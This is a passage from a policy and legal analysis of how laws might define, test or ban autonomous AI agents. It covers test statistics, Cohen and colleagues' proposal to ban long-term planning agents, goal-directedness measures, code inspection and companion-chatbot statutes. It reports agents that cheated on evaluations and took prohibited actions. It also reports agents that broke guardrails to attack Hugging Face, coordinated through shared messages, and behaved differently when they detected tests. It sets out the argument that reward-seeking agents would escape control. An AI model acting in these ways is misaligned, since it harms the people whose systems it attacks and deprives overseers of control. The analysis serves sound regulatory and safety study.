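Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the equation becomes *np* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A system with that rate would commit about 3,000 violations in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. Testers would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to one violation in a million uses.

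Tests of dangerous conduct are usually far smaller than that. In AISI's live-internet runs, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine clean runs leave an upper bound of 28%. (The shortcut gives 33%, because it is less accurate for small *n*.)

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but they were not in either live incident. One of AISI's agents left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In the OpenAI incident, METR looked at 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. A thousand clean runs with each agent on its own would be weak evidence of what the same agents do once they can read each other's messages.

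A second assumption is that the tests resemble actual use, but two tests of the same models gave opposite results. OpenAI used the lessons of the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In AISI's simulation, Astra behaved much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be accurate, because the tests measured conduct in different situations. But a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's result and applied the rule of three would have calculated a low upper bound for Astra that did not apply to the situations AISI created. Models may also behave differently when they detect a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its result.

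Regulators would also have to choose a pass mark. AISI said in July that every model it had tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 12.6% of runs, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in 7.8%. A rule that allowed no cheating would have prohibited every model AISI tested, but a rule that allowed some would need a scale of seriousness, so that looking up an answer on a forbidden website counts for less than attacking a stranger's computer.

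### Acting before the harm

Supporters of a behavior test can argue that it targets harm and leaves harmless designs alone. A system with an execution loop and persistent memory stays legal as long as it never enters a computer without permission. The Hugging Face incident provides some support for this argument. Some agents found the message board, described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and declined to take part. An inspector who looked only at design would have had trouble telling them apart from the agents that attacked, since both groups were working on the same kind of task in the same test environment. But the fact that such similar agents behaved differently also limits what a behavior test can prove, because good behavior by one copy of a model is weak evidence about the next copy.

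The main objection is that the test applies too late. After the break-in, Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, and Australia plans to move the Medicare statistics to a better-protected site. But nobody could take back a dangerous virus that an agent had helped to release. A ban that begins with the first violation fails if that violation is irreversible, which is the case where the ban matters most. Testing agents before release helps, but it leaves the statistical uncertainty that the rule of three describes.

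Part of the answer may be to act on small violations. OpenAI dates the first message that an agent left for others on its server to May 12 and the first unauthorized internet access to May 26, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A law that required a company to suspend a system after a minor breach would have applied by then. OpenAI has since adopted a version of this rule for its own research. After the most severe alerts, its staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule does not protect against an agent whose first violation is serious, and it works only if somebody is monitoring the agent at the time.

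## The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

If an agent's first violation could be irreversible, a legislature may want to stop developers from building such agents at all. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed a ban of this kind in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page article in *Science*. Michael Cohen, the lead author, was a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his four co-authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

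The ban would apply to long-term planning agents. When Cohen discussed the article on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, the host said it defines such an agent as any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". This would cover a program designed to maximize a company's profits over ten years, but probably not one that plans a single day's deliveries. Cohen said the central example in current research is reinforcement learning with a long horizon.

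CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from the Berkeley center where Cohen worked, quotes the main rule that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). The article also calls for mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build them. Because the offense is building the agent, the legal test has to be usable before there is a finished agent to examine.

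### The argument that testing cannot work

Cohen's argument in the interview comes down to six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent that learns to maximize long-term reward will be very good at it.
2. Maximizing long-term reward requires removing threats to it, and people who can switch the agent off are a threat.
3. Such an agent will therefore probably try to escape human control if it can.
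4. No safety test can rule this out. A real opportunity to escape may end in an escape, and an agent that recognizes a fake one can behave well until its release.
5. Nobody has a theory that would establish the agent's safety without a test.
6. Developers should not build a system that could escape human control unless someone can establish that it won't.

Cohen concludes that developers should not yet build long-term planning agents capable of escaping human control, but would relax the ban once researchers know how to make such agents safe.

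Cohen supported the second premise with a longer argument from an earlier paper. An agent that learns from reward must work out what earns it. If the agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses, it will consider that it might get more reward by interfering with the mechanism that delivers it. Once the agent controlled that mechanism and had set its reward to the maximum, its main remaining incentive would be to prevent any interruption, and more resources would always reduce that risk a little further. The argument assumes that the agent can experiment without giving up much and that a takeover is possible. The Hugging Face agents, which were apparently trying to trick their scorer, offer the argument limited support, because they sought a better score on one test, which is far less than lasting control over the people who run the test.

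The argument for a ban depends most on the fourth premise. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", so meeting the definition does not make an agent dangerous. If inspectors could recognize the safe ones, a government could license them after testing, much as California licenses self-driving cars, and would not need a ban.

One alternative to a ban is to test agents in a simulation realistic enough to pass for the real world. Cohen expects this to work only until an agent recognizes the simulation, and hundreds of successful studies on weaker agents would then be irrelevant to that one. Some models already behave differently when they detect a test. His argument is a convincing one against relying on simulation permanently. It is a weaker reason to ban agents that cannot yet recognize a test, but regulators would struggle to identify those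 agents, because an agent that was fooled and an agent that was pretending to be fooled would both pass.

### Deciding which agents are capable enough

The article judges an agent's capability by what goes into building it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the article as calling systems "dangerously capable" if developers train them "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". In the interview, Cohen said regulators might apply this by listing the abilities that would let an agent escape control, then estimating what resources and kind of training could produce them. A long-term planning agent above that estimate would be illegal to build.

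One measure of resources is a compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Cohen called this measure crude and did not settle on a number, but he mentioned ten to a power in the twenties or possibly the thirties. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however much computing went into them, because he expects their output to stay close to what a person could produce.

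The proposed ban therefore combines an architecture test with a proxy for capability. It covers a system only if the developer designed and trained it to choose plans by their long-term results and used enough resources to make it dangerous. A small route planner stays legal because it is weak, as does a very large text predictor, because it does not choose plans by their results.

An inspector with access to the training records could check much of this. The SAE levels for cars also depend on design intentions, but a maker can change a car's level by changing what it asks of the driver. A developer that trains an agent by reward has to write code to calculate the reward, and that code is better evidence of what the developer wanted than a manual or a press release.

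Osogami objects that training compute is the article's only specific criterion and that it misses abilities an agent gains after training. An agent can use a model to propose many plans, follow each several steps ahead and keep the best, which takes compute at run time but none in training. He also doubts that a limit on run-time compute would work, because several copies can search in parallel, one run can reuse the stored results of another, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

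This is a good objection to the threshold, but not to the definition. A program that searches for the plan with the best long-term result is a long-term planning agent no matter how little training it had. Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold, but this would ban more agents that are too weak to be dangerous. Cohen already expects the ban to stop some harmless systems, and he argues that waiting for a more precise boundary is too dangerous.

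Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take *T*. Inspectors could count actions in a log without knowing the agent's goal. But the developer decides what counts as one action, and a single action could start a script containing a thousand commands. The limit would also need to cover groups of agents. The agents in the OpenAI incident left messages for one another, so each could have stopped after a few actions and let the next one continue.

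### Reward and the length of the horizon

Training matters to the definition because it determines which outputs a system learns to produce. A model trained to predict text learns to produce the word that came next in the original, even if the writer's plan was bad. Reinforcement learning instead rewards plans according to their results, even plans that no person would have thought of.

The usual mathematical form also specifies how much the future counts. The agent learns to maximize a discounted sum of rewards:

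*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. If every reward equals 1, the sum is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

This total is called the effective horizon, because the agent values the endless series as much as that number of undiscounted steps. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is under two minutes if a step lasts one second and about four days if it lasts an hour. A law that capped γ, or the number of steps, would also have to fix the length of a step. Otherwise a developer could extend the horizon in time by making each step longer. For a language model, a step might be one word, one command or one completed job.

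Even with the unit fixed, rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect an agent's choices. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its value, so a reward of 1,000 at that distance outweighs a reward of 1 now. Developers who train language models on whole tasks often use no discount and give one score at the end. The formula then gives an infinite horizon, and the length of the task sets the real limit. A drafter would do better to limit the time between an action and the last reward that can depend on it.

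Developers could evade that limit too. Suppose a company rewards its agent at the end of each day according to a forecast of the company's profits in five years. The training records would show a horizon of one day, but the agent would learn to prefer plans with good five-year forecasts. An inspector therefore has to check what the reward measures as well as when the agent receives it.

Cohen has described a design, Boxed Myopic AI, with a limit that would be harder to evade. The agent works with one person in a sealed room and tries to maximize only the reward it receives during that session. The session ends before the door opens, so the agent has no incentive to influence anything outside. Cohen acknowledges that this isolation would be inconvenient for some uses, and most companies that want an agent to deal with customers or suppliers could not use it.

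### Checking whether a system acts for the sake of effects

Training records may be missing or incomplete, and an inspector would then have to find out from the system itself whether it prefers plans for their effects. Observing good results is not enough, because a system can produce them without being an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule by which they choose actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very effective at reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

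Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse goes right. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse now goes left, it was going right because of the cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

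The result depends on what the inspector counts as the system. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent by this test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy is fixed once training ends. An inspector who tested only the finished product could therefore clear a system even if training had selected all of its behavior for its long-term effects. This supports the article's emphasis on how developers design and train a system.

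The test also requires extensive control over the system's surroundings. The experimenter has to change the effects of the system's actions, ensure that the system can learn of the change, and include the outcome that the system pursues. Even then, the method can report agents that don't exist. To rule out such errors, Kenton and colleagues need five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Researchers can come close to this in a small simulation, but nobody could do it with a company's suppliers and customers.

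The test also does not measure how far ahead a system plans. An inspector could adapt it by changing only the distant effects of an action, for example by letting an invoice agent learn that paying one supplier early leads to higher prices six months later, with everything before then unchanged. If the agent then pays later, it may be taking effects six months away into account, or it may have interpreted the information as a hint about what its user wanted. An agent that recognized the test could also ignore the information on purpose.

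MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) offer a measure with degrees in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse with two options goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal also gives 80%, and its average score, using natural logarithms, is

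0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has a goal-directedness of 0.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if every influence of today's choices on next week passes through the state of the world tomorrow, a system must be at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow as toward next week. A system with no measurable goal-directedness toward tomorrow therefore has none toward next week, and an inspector could clear it without waiting until then. But a high score for tomorrow would not establish that a system plans for next week.

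In practice the inspector would have to measure everything about tomorrow that could matter next week, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that scores depend heavily on the choice of variables. Leaving out the variable the system is trying to affect may make the score misleadingly low. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text reveals little, because any system that always gives the same output for the same input can get the maximum score. Two nearly identical systems can also get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different situations. Computing the measure requires running many alternative policies in the same environment, which may be impractical outside small problems. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid of 40 squares in their experiments. A court would have good reason to reject such a score as the only evidence for banning a system.

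### Current language models under the definition

Cohen described the chatbots of September 2024 as an "unholy hybrid". Their strength came from imitating human text, but developers had also trained them on people's ratings of their replies, which made them technically reinforcement learners, though weak ones. Since then developers have made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, on programming and other tasks that take many steps. Whether a model falls under the ban depends on which of these methods its developer used:

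| Training | What earns the reward | Long-term planning agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | No reward; the model imitates | No |
| Ratings of single replies | One reply that a person likes | Probably not, since the horizon is one reply |
| Programming tasks that take hours | Working code at the end | Depends on what the law counts as "long" |
| Running a simulated business for a year | The final profit | Yes |

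A commercial model usually goes through more than one of these stages, and developers use the same model in both services and agents. If the law counted tasks of a few hours as long tasks, a developer could not build a model that exceeded the compute threshold this way, even for a product that only translates letters. The developer could offer a version without the long tasks, but would have to train it separately. If the law counted only tasks of months as long, today's methods might stay legal. But a model trained on shorter tasks can still pursue a longer one when an execution loop keeps calling it and stores its notes.

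Experiments only partly show how far these models pursue goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has. A model's score therefore falls if it fails a task it could have done, but not if it lacked the ability. Most of the Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI models tested were not fully goal-directed. Those models are now more than a year old, and a developer could raise the score with further training, so the result would not be a safe basis for exempting language models.

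*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also checks the model's internal activity for information about the goal before and after the model reasons. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behavior. Such checks might eventually avoid the problem that an agent can fake its behavior during a test. So far, however, finding that a model represents a goal does not establish how far ahead the model plans for that goal.

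Cohen's exemption for imitators creates another difficulty. The interviewer suggested that predicting human text very well might require superhuman ability. Cohen agreed that a model might have such ability internally, but said the model would use it to produce text about as effective as a person's. He also thought it plausible that someone could unlock the ability by retraining the model toward another objective. A developer could therefore legally build a huge imitator and let someone else add a short period of reinforcement learning. To prevent this, the law would have to count the computing used to train the original model as part of the computing used for the new agent.

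### Scientist AI and other systems the ban would permit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues have since proposed Scientist AI, a system that would do much of the work people want from advanced AI without being an agent (*Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). It would form theories to explain observations and use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Its designers intend it to have no lasting goals, so it would not favor an answer because of the effects that answer might have. The ban proposed in 2024 would allow it at any size. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

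*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also argues for narrow AI, which can exceed human ability in one area, such as detecting cancer in medical images, but lacks expert knowledge of persuasion or hacking. Such a system could not escape human control by itself, although narrow agents with different skills might cooperate to do so. According to the paper, any AI plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time, which is a reason to restrict long-term planning in particular.

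A powerful predictor may not stay free of goals. A good enough model of the world would include the predictor itself and the effects of its answers. If training rewarded answers for their consequences, even by accident, it could teach the predictor to steer events. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have to show that their training rewards accuracy alone.

A predictor can also become part of an agent without being changed. Kenton and colleagues analyze a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor chooses the actions the critic rates highest. The critic is trained only to be accurate, and the actor is trained only to follow the critic's ratings, but together they form a system that tries to influence the reward. A customer could build something similar with a short program that has Scientist AI estimate the chance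 of success for each of a thousand plans and then carries out the most promising one.

The customer's combined system would be a long-term planning agent under the 2024 definition. But almost all the computing would have gone into the predictor, which is legal. A compute threshold would cover the combined system only if regulators counted the operations behind every component. They would then have to monitor everyone who can send the predictor large numbers of questions, as well as the few companies that can afford to train one.

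## Reading autonomy from source code

Since a short program can turn a passive predictor into an agent, a legislature could define agents by that program rather than by the model. *Mind The Gap*, a survey of eleven legal, policy and industry texts, supports this approach. It argues that the texts tend to confuse a model's capabilities with the way the software around it works. On this account, a leading model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model with an execution loop and write access to a database has a great deal.

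The paper bases its own definition on the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. It defines an agentic AI system as an autonomous system that pursues defined goals by perceiving context, planning, and acting in several steps through tools, external systems and other agents. The system does this "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", adapts to human feedback, and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". This definition would make a poor legal test. An inspector would have to decide what counts as planning or as minimal intervention, and the definition never mentions a loop. The guardrails condition is worse, because an agent that broke through its guardrails, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, would arguably no longer meet the definition.

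The control points the paper names are more useful to an inspector. They are the system prompt (standing instructions the developer adds to every request), the tool permissions, the sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the program can reach) and the orchestration code, which runs the loop. Developers make a decision about each of these and usually record it in writing.

### A loop in eight lines

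A minimal agent with a memory file could look like this. The arrows mark what an inspector would look for.

```
1  notes = read_file("memory.txt")           <-- persistent memory
2  history = [instructions, goal, notes]     <-- system prompt
3  repeat at most 50 times:                  <-- execution loop and its limit
4      reply = model(history)
5      if reply is "finished": leave the loop
6      result = run(reply, allowed_tools)    <-- tool permissions; no approval step
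7      history = history + [reply, result]   <-- result goes back to the model
8  write_file("memory.txt", history)         <-- persistent memory
```

An AI service would need only lines 2, 4 and 6, once each. The invoice product that waits for a person's approval would have one more line, just before line 6. The sandbox does not appear in the code because it depends on the computer that runs the program, so the inspector would have to read the deployment settings too. *Agents as Software* (2026) similarly states that agents' behavior depends on prompts, tool descriptions, policies and memory as well as on orchestration code.

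In most current products, "memory" means only what lines 1 and 8 do. The program adds old text to the next request, and the model does not change. *Mind The Gap* criticizes the New South Wales government for describing agents as adapting "continuously through learning". A law based on that description might require a new certificate whenever an agent "learned" something, and put too little emphasis on what the developer chose to store. A drafter who includes memory in a definition, as New York did for companion chatbots, can avoid this by referring to stored information.

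### Scoring ten applications

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried to score autonomy by reading code without running it. They chose ten applications that use AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers scored each application low, middle or high on five attributes, mostly by looking for particular settings, and then agreed on a final score.

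| Attribute | What earned the highest autonomy score | Applications with that score | Agreement between raters (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can run any code it writes | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | The code runs outside a container that would protect the computer | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | No limit on the number of rounds | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | The setting for human input is "never" | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
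| Observability | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of raters who agreed, and *P*ₑ is the share expected if raters had assigned scores at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa across all attributes was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement.

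The low kappa for actions matters because a ban on agents depends heavily on what they can do. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add custom tools or a second framework, which makes the code harder to review. Part of the cause may also be statistical. Eight of the ten applications received the same score for actions, so chance agreement was about 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to agreement in about 78% of pairs. Orchestration scores were more spread out, so its much higher kappa corresponds to about 80%. (Both estimates treat the final scores as if they were the individual ratings.) The raters may therefore have agreed about equally often on the two attributes, but disagreement in about a fifth of pairs is still a lot for a test that decides whether a product is legal.

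Some information was missing from the settings. For example, an application can have one agent that consults the user while directing several others that never do. The scoring also did not distinguish an agent that needs approval for every mouse click from one that needs it only after trying several tools. Cihon and colleagues left out an agent's goals, its interactions with other agents and what happens when it fails, because these depend on the model or on how people use the product.

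### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by how much they involve their users. They treat this as a design decision, separate from ability. To illustrate it, they take one agent with a fixed model, tools and computer, give it one request for a research report, and describe how a developer could build it at each of five levels:

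| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and calls on the agent for searches or summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and consults the user about preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only for approvals, passwords and problems it cannot solve |
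| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs or switch the agent off |

*Mind The Gap* rejects the idea of levels, arguing that adding an execution loop changes a system's structure and is not a matter of degree. That is true of the loop, but checking for a loop does not distinguish the invoice product that waits for approval from the one that doesn't. The paper also describes autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step before the software acts. Confirmation does come in degrees, since a developer can require it for every payment, for payments above $1,000 or for none.

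Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but argue that it misses how agents and users interact. They would first test the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, testers give it progressively more help until it does, and the kind of help determines the level. The level therefore depends partly on ability, which the classification was supposed to exclude. If neither of two agents has to ask before acting, the less competent one could still receive a lower level because it fails without help.

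Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same levels to rate agents that organizations build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels.

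As with the SAE levels for cars, one product can operate at several levels. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent's interface ranges from answering questions at level 1 to acting on websites at level 4. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs an agent and at level 5 once events trigger that agent automatically. A law would therefore have to assign a level to each configuration, not to the product. Since Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, the law would also have to rule out approval by an agent, as in the Hugging Face attack.

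### What an inspector can establish

Reading code is cheaper than running an agent and cannot trigger a harmful action. But the inspector needs the code, and Staufer and colleagues classify 23 of their 30 agents as fully closed source. For the other seven, only the framework or harness is public. An inspector would have to obtain the rest, including the current settings, and check that the files match what the company runs.

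Software can do much of the reading if it has access to the source code. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a tool that maps the agents, prompts, tools, memory and control rules in a program. Its developers ran it on 5,399 agent programs. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68.

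An unlimited loop is a narrower category than an agent, but it can still be hard to recognize in code. Two thirds of the confirmed cases came from LangGraph and AutoGen, frameworks in which a developer can create a loop by connecting components, without writing anything like line 3. When Hou and colleagues removed information about such frameworks from the tool, it reported 276 cases instead of 74 and still missed seven of the 68 real ones.

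The tool first applies fixed rules and then uses a language model to discard false alarms. The rules produced the same 340 candidates in each of three runs, but after the language model filtered them, the tool kept 68 of the confirmed cases in one run, 64 in another and 60 in the third. A company could reasonably object to a ban that depended on which run the inspector used, so a person would still have to review the result.

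Code inspection also can't establish what an agent will do once it is running. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a check that finds no approval step on a query for customer records. The missing step is a reason for concern before release, but it doesn't prove that a violation will occur, and a clean result doesn't guarantee good behavior. *Mind The Gap* goes too far in describing an agent's behavior as strictly bounded by its instructions, tool permissions and code. The files for OpenAI's July tests would presumably have shown such limits, but the agents got around them.

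### Moving the loop, or doing without it

A customer could easily add the missing loop to a program that carries out only one step, as with the invoice tool that drafts one payment at a time. A vendor could also delete line 3, save the history to a file after every step and have the computer's scheduler start the program once a minute. The program would then behave in much the same way without containing a loop. An inspector would have to examine the scheduler and the customer's additions as well as the vendor's code.

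Vendors may not even need to evade the test, because planning increasingly takes place inside the model. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, describe this change with two formulas. In older agents, the action *a* depends on external software *f* that controls the model's own policy π_θ:

*a* = *f*(π_θ)

The software might tell the model to write a plan, then give it one step at a time, and an inspector could read those instructions. In the newer design, the agent's policy is simply the model's policy:

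π_agent ≡ π_θ

Sang and colleagues trace this to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1 to plan and o3 to decide when to use tools. The same eight lines of code could now run a model that loses track after three steps or one that can work for days. Under a definition based on training, like the one in the proposal to ban long-term planning agents, a regulator would look for the difference in the training records.

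The second formula is an idealization, because a model only produces output and some program still has to carry out the actions. An inspector can therefore usually tell from the code that a system acts, even without being able to tell how far ahead it plans. But the source may not contain the loop. If line 6 lets the model run code, a single reply can contain a whole program with its own loop, which did not exist when the inspector read the source. Eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored allowed this.

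Memory could become harder for an inspector to find in the same way, because it may not be stored in a file like `memory.txt`. Sang and colleagues describe a research system, MemoryLLM, that instead stores information in values inside the model and updates them as it runs.

### Ordinary software with loops

A test for an execution loop and persistent memory could also catch software that nobody considers an agent, if the drafter described those features too broadly. A nightly backup script loops through a list of files, copies those that have changed and records what it did. A build pipeline, which compiles and tests a program whenever a developer changes it, repeats failed steps and keeps earlier results. Hou and colleagues had to filter out many harmless loops of this kind, such as code that reads a long list page by page. Without the filter, the number of candidates rose from 340 to 696.

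The obvious remedy is to require that a model's output determine the next action. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that developers' own definitions differ on this. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which arguably describes the backup script too. Anthropic's definition requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which excludes both the script and an ordinary build pipeline.

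Even then, the definition would cover some harmless systems. In Bisheng, one of the projects that Hou and colleagues examined, a loop continues as long as the model's output contains a request for another web search. A chat service that looks things up before answering could have the same structure. The drafter could exempt systems whose tools only read information, which would exclude search systems but still cover those that make payments. However, the exemption would work only if the tools stayed limited to reading, and the agent in the Medicare case wrote files during what was meant to be research.

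### Who would answer for the agent

*Mind The Gap* gives the example of a company that downloads a model, runs it in a loop using LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and gives it access to a live database. The model's developer may never learn of this, and the toolkit's developer supplied code that thousands of other products use. The company assembled the prohibited system, so it is the natural target of a ban.

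But there are many such companies, and they often can't examine everything they use. Staufer and colleagues call an agent built on a business platform a "joint product" of the platform and its customer. The customer has no way to inspect the model, while the platform can't anticipate every use. If the law held only the customer responsible, inspectors would have to find and visit thousands of small businesses, many of which would not know they had built something that legally counts as an agent.

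Banning the frameworks would affect everyone who builds on them and achieve little, because anyone can rewrite the loop. Their default settings are a better target. Cihon and colleagues found that most applications kept AutoGen's defaults, though Composio consistently overrode the one that confines code to a container. A law could require frameworks to come with containers and approval steps enabled by default, and hold whoever disables them responsible for the result.

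The model's developer is the easiest of the three to find. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it could look for long series of requests that each include the result of the previous action, and report customers who appear to be running unattended agents. It could not do this for a model that customers download and run themselves.

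## Companion chatbot laws in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, includes persistent memory in its definition of the product. It took effect on November 5, 2025. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, regulates nearly the same product but defines it mainly by its capabilities.

New York and California regulate companion chatbots but do not ban them. In New York, an operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. The other main duty is to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human, according to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1702* (2026). California has a similar protocol rule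 and requires a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The two laws contain working definitions that are useful for drafting a ban on agents. Both definitions involve memory, and New York's also involves initiative, meaning the software does something its user did not ask for.

### The two definitions

New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), covers a system designed to simulate a relationship by means of three listed features. California's, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has no such list of features and depends on whether the system can meet a user's social needs. The elements of both fall into the three kinds of test as follows:

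| State | Element | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| New York | "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" | Architecture, but dependent on the developer's intent |
| New York | "retaining information on prior interactions or user sessions" | Architecture |
| New York | "asking unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" | Behavior |
| New York | "sustaining an ongoing dialogue concerning matters personal to the user" | Behavior |
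| California | "natural language interface" | Architecture |
| California | "adaptive, human-like responses" | Behavior |
| California | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Capability |
| California | "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" | Behavior |
| California | "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" | Capability, which usually depends on memory |

*The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey of chatbot bills by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls California's definition capability-based and New York's behavior-based. The New York label is only partly right, because an inspector could establish from code and settings that a chatbot keeps information between sessions, without reading any conversations. Checking for unprompted questions would require transcripts or test conversations. The word "designed" in New York's definition also limits all three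 features. A writing assistant that remembers the plot of a user's novel retains information, but its developer may not have meant it to simulate a relationship.

California's definition is harder to audit. Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight*, a law firm's comparison of the two laws, notes that the statute doesn't define "social needs" or "anthropomorphic features". The easiest way to prove that a chatbot can meet social needs is to find people who have already formed a relationship with it. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the design of general-purpose chatbots has led to intense social and romantic relationships. It would be much harder for a company to prove that its chatbot can't meet social needs, because a lonely person may find comfort in a very simple program.

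### Four products under both laws

The results below for four common products are predictions, because there are no official rulings to go by. The middle column shows what would happen if any one of New York's three features were enough for the law to apply.

| Product | New York as written ("and") | New York with "or" | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app that remembers its users and asks how they feel | Covered | Covered | Covered |
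| General chatbot, memory on | Probably not covered | Covered if designed to simulate a relationship | Probably covered |
| The same chatbot, memory off | Probably not covered | Covered if designed to simulate a relationship | Unclear |
| Customer-service bot | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered if it does nothing else |

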